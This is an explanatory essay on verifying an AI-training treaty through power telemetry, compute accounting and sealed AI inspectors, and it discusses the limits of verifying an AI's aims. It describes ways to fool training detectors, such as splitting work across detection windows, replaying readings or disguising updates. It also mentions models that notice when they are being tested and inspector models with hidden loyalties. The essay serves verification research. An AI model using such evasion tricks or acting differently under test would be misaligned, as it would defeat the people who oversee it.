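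MIRI similarly thinks a site with 100,000 H100s would be easy to find and one with 10,000 fairly easy, but it is unsure about 1,000 and thinks fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Satellites and electricity records should therefore be good at catching a secret attempt to train a model at the scale of recent frontier models, but poor at catching small violations. Small violations matter less unless better training methods make small clusters dangerous, which the research ban is supposed to prevent.

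Software that combines several kinds of evidence would be harder to evade. A data centre that looks like an ordinary warehouse from above may use far more electricity than a warehouse should. An underground data centre may give off heat or vibrations. Someone could also put computers under the sea, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether this would work at the scale needed for frontier models. A state could instead divide a training run between many small sites, which is another reason to track the chips themselves.

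### Telling training from other computing

Inspectors at a declared data centre need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. The two activities leave different physical traces. In training, the model makes a prediction, then a program works out how each of the model's internal numbers contributed to the error and adjusts them. Working out the contributions takes about twice as much computing as making the prediction. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text.

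Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a simple detector could distinguish AI training from other work on a chip. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, covering AI training, running finished models, and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their detector was about as narrow as an AI can be. It was a *random forest*, a collection of 400 decision trees that vote on what kind of work a chip is doing, and it could do nothing else.

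The detector was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. It did this without examining the contents of the model or its training data, so owners would have less reason to worry about exposing their secrets.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to fool the detector. In the last round, they exploited how it worked. It judged activity in windows as short as five seconds, so they ran four seconds of training across the boundary between two windows, filling less than half of each. Tricks like this got past the existing detector up to 94% of the time. After they retrained it on some of these tricks, it caught 43% to 87% of the training hidden by tricks it had not seen. When they spread disguised training over several chips, it caught at least 99.6%. That is encouraging, because any training run large enough to worry about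 would need many chips.

These results hold only if the readings are genuine, but the owner's software supplies them, so an owner could record readings from a permitted job and play them back during a forbidden one. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping their own probe around a chip's power cables. From five-second recordings of the current, their detector distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before.

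They also tested four ways of disguising training, each with a detector trained on the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the disguises. It caught only 48–88% with the fourth, in which the operator trained a small part of the model and mixed these updates with a lot of ordinary use. The chip's power dips briefly whenever a model updates, and a rule that looked for this dip raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. A cheat who loses half their speed needs twice as many chips or twice as much time, which gives the other layers a better chance of detecting the training.

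Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, so their method may not be as accurate across a data centre with 10,000. Someone also has to install and guard their probe. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a different approach for cases where inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. This involves giving the chip tasks and measuring how it responds, since a chip that is busy with something else should respond differently.

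Inspectors might not need a detector everywhere if the connections between chips were limited, because chips must exchange much more data to train a model together than to answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections within small groups of chips, for example 128, and outside connections just fast enough for text. The chips could then run existing models, but using them together for a large training run would be very inefficient. This is one of the more practical ideas because it needs only small changes to existing equipment, although new ways of training over slow connections would make it less effective.

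All these methods are meant to detect training, which may no longer be the only danger. When MIRI wrote its draft, it thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up research on superintelligence much. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in October 2026 suggests that this is changing. A data centre running models that design better AI would have much the same power draw as one running models that answer customers, so inspectors would need to know what the models were working on to tell the two apart.

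### Reading the logs

In *compute accounting*, data centres record what every chip did, and inspectors check whether the records account for all the chips' time. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for 700,000 of those hours. At half speed, the missing 20,000 would be enough for about 7 × 10²² operations. That is well below the 10²⁴ at which MIRI's ban begins, but above the level that needs approval. Fifteen such data centres working together could pass 10²⁴ in a month without any of them looking very suspicious, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps across sites.

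The records contain business secrets and customers' data, so no company would simply hand them over. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which the owner gives inspectors only a signed *hash* of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Later, the inspectors choose records at random and ask to check them in a secure environment. If a record matches its hash, the owner has not altered it since handing over the hash.

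Random checks work well against cheating that takes a long time, because the cheat has to falsify many records. If inspectors check 1% of the records and 500 are false, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 99%. If only 50 are false, the chance is about 39%. These figures assume that checking a false record reveals that it is false. The main method is to rerun part of the declared job and see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to defeat such reruns as an open problem.

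Narrow AI could compare millions of log entries with power readings, chip purchases and electricity bills, and flag records for closer inspection. Inspectors should still pick some records at random, because an owner who knew how the software selected them could make false records look ordinary.

### A bounded inspector

Checking a rule sometimes requires understanding secret material, such as a company's training code. A human inspector who read it could still remember it after leaving. An AI inspector could read the material in a sealed environment, give one answer and then lose everything it had read.

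Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, call this a *trusted capable model environment*. Applied to a treaty, it would work like this:

1. Both countries agree on a model, the exact question, the material it may read and the answers it may give. The question might be whether a set of training code uses any banned method, with YES and NO as the only answers.
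2. The inspected country loads its material into the environment, which has no other connection to the outside.
3. The model reads the material and answers.
4. The environment erases the material and anything the model worked out along the way. The model itself does not change, so it cannot learn from one inspection and use the knowledge in another.

This inspector is limited in all three ways described at the start. It has one task, runs briefly, and can affect the world only by choosing between two words. Even a badly aligned model could do little harm directly, although a false answer could start or conceal a crisis.

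The inspected country has to trust that only the answer gets out. One YES or NO reveals very little, but the answers to 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million. The countries would therefore have to agree on which questions inspectors could ask and how many. Information can also leak through physical signals such as timing and power use, the same kinds of signals that help inspectors detect training.

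The inspecting country has to trust that the material is genuine and complete, because a cheat could load harmless code and keep the real code elsewhere. Signed hashes and random reruns can link the code in the environment to the code the chips ran, so the bounded inspector depends on the other layers working.

Both countries also have to trust the model. If they use an open model, the inspected country can rewrite its code and test it on its own copy until the model answers NO. If one country keeps the model secret, the other cannot check it for hidden loyalties. They could reduce both problems by agreeing on several models and choosing one at random after the inspected country has committed to its material, though a trick that works on one model may work on others.

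The model must also be competent. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to check whether people had coloured the points of a network correctly, and it was right only 35% of the time. Current models are far more capable, but it is still useful to know that the model was better at writing a program to do the check than at doing it directly. When a question has an exact answer, such as how many operations a run used, the inspector should probably use an ordinary program and keep the AI for questions that require judgment.

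A working prototype now exists for simpler tasks. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran language models in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that outside software cannot read and that can prove which program it is running. They found that a model could still repeat secrets in its answers, so they trained it to resist this and added a program that checked and reworded its output. The resulting system leaked very little and did almost as well as the original model on three kinds of task, such as answering questions about a private document.

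Their design assumes that everyone trusts the company that made the chip, such as Intel or Nvidia. China would have good reason to hesitate before loading its military's training code into an American chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes to avoid this problem by having each side repeat the calculations and compare results. The only parts both countries would have to trust are simple analogue ones that each could inspect. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools of this kind could let states and companies prove that they are following rules without exposing their secrets. That seems plausible for narrow questions, but nobody has yet shown that such a system can withstand a determined state.

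### Could a project prove that its AI is limited?

A project that built a limited AI to stop dangerous AI development would have to convince its rivals that the AI would do nothing else. The tools for checking a treaty could help with part of this. Hashes could show that the model in the data centre was the one inspectors had tested. Network taps could show that it had no unexpected outside connections. Secure chips could make it stop on an agreed date unless several countries renewed its licence.

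They could not show what the AI would try to do. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although their first stages were identical. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the radiation from their warheads, but no instrument can measure an AI's intentions. Two models with the same number of parameters, running on the same chips and using the same power, could behave completely differently.

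Inspectors could test the model, but current models often detect signs that they are being tested, and mathematical proofs do not yet cover a general AI acting among people. Even a perfect inspection of one copy would not rule out another copy elsewhere with different instructions. Limits on where, when and with how much computing an AI runs are therefore easier to verify than limits on its aims. The difficulty of verifying aims is a particular problem for a limited AI that must break into other countries' computers to do its job, because inspectors could not make it safe by disconnecting it. It is much less of a problem for a random forest that reads power meters, because rivals can see everything that system can do.

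### Why an alarm should lead to an inspection

The false-alarm problem described earlier gets worse as violations get rarer. Suppose a million large computing jobs run worldwide each year, and ten of them break the treaty. A detector that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful jobs will raise about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real.

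The detectors tested so far are less accurate than that. The 3.06% rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured would produce more than 30,000 false alarms. Inspectors could set the detector to flag only the jobs it rated most likely to be training, but they would then miss more violations. The detector also flags training of any size, much of which would be legal, so inspectors would need further evidence to decide whether a flagged job broke any rule.

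A second check can remove most false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose inspectors rerun part of each of the 1,010 flagged jobs, and this clears 99% of the lawful ones while missing 1% of the violations. That would leave about ten false alarms and ten true ones. Inspectors could settle these with twenty challenge inspections, even if all were in one country, whereas 1,000 inspections would far exceed what MIRI's draft allows. A second detector that also relied on power readings would help less, because both might wrongly flag the same unusual but lawful jobs.

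If alarms shut chips down automatically, the original detector would stop 1,000 lawful jobs along with ten violations. Some of those jobs might run a hospital's diagnostic software or a country's air defences. A rival could also learn what sets off the detector and use it to switch off another country's computers. MIRI's draft would allow chips that the council can disable remotely when nobody can verify what they are doing. It also mentions a stronger option in which the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's clusters. If a false alarm triggered such a shutdown, it would be hard to distinguish from an attack. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any system that both checks and enforces, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

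For a training run, inspection is usually fast enough. The 390 chips in the earlier example would need a month to break the ban, and inspectors could arrive within 24 hours. The owner could delete files in the meantime, but the hashes would show that records were missing. But a running AI that was breaking into other computers could do serious damage in a day. In that case, a temporary pause would be a reasonable compromise, provided a person approved it and the owner could resume from a saved copy if the alarm was false.

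Past treaties suggest a similar division of work. Uppsala University (2026) compared arms-control agreements and found that permanent inspection bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected one another directly. It recommends continuous monitoring of AI computing as the main method and visits as a backup.

### The politics of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for tools like these. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says the world lacks "the technical and governance tools" to set the pace together. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. The letter's page later listed 1,171 signatures, up from the 1,134 reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signers include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

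*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the release of increasingly powerful systems, and that leaders of other large AI companies joined him. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Verification is supposed to reduce such suspicion, since a country that could inspect American data centres would not have to take American companies at their word.

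Amodei set out a more detailed plan for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. The waiting period for new models would last perhaps 60 to 90 days. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. People who want a long halt object instead that the wait would probably gain only months.

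The waiting period would also be hard to check from outside. It limits what a company does with a model it has already trained, so a detector that looks for training would not pick up a violation. Evaluators inside the company might catch one with help from software that reads the logs, so they matter more to the plan than it may seem. A foreign government would want its own evaluators, but Amodei's plan concerns American legislation.

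The talks between the United States and China have not yet reached such details. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. As Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but did not explain them. In its account, China said that AI should always remain under human control. Neither phrase sets a limit that inspectors could measure, such as 10²⁴ operations.

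If the two countries agree on a limit, they will probably want to inspect each other. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties did the inspecting themselves in 58 of 61 verification arrangements in two-country arms-control agreements. To inspect each other, the two countries would need equipment that both had tested, and most of it does not exist yet.

MIRI's draft lists steps that governments could take immediately. One is a hotline between American and Chinese officials, which the new incident channel somewhat resembles. Others are locating the world's AI chips and developing chips that can accurately report how they are used. Either government could begin the last two without the other's agreement.
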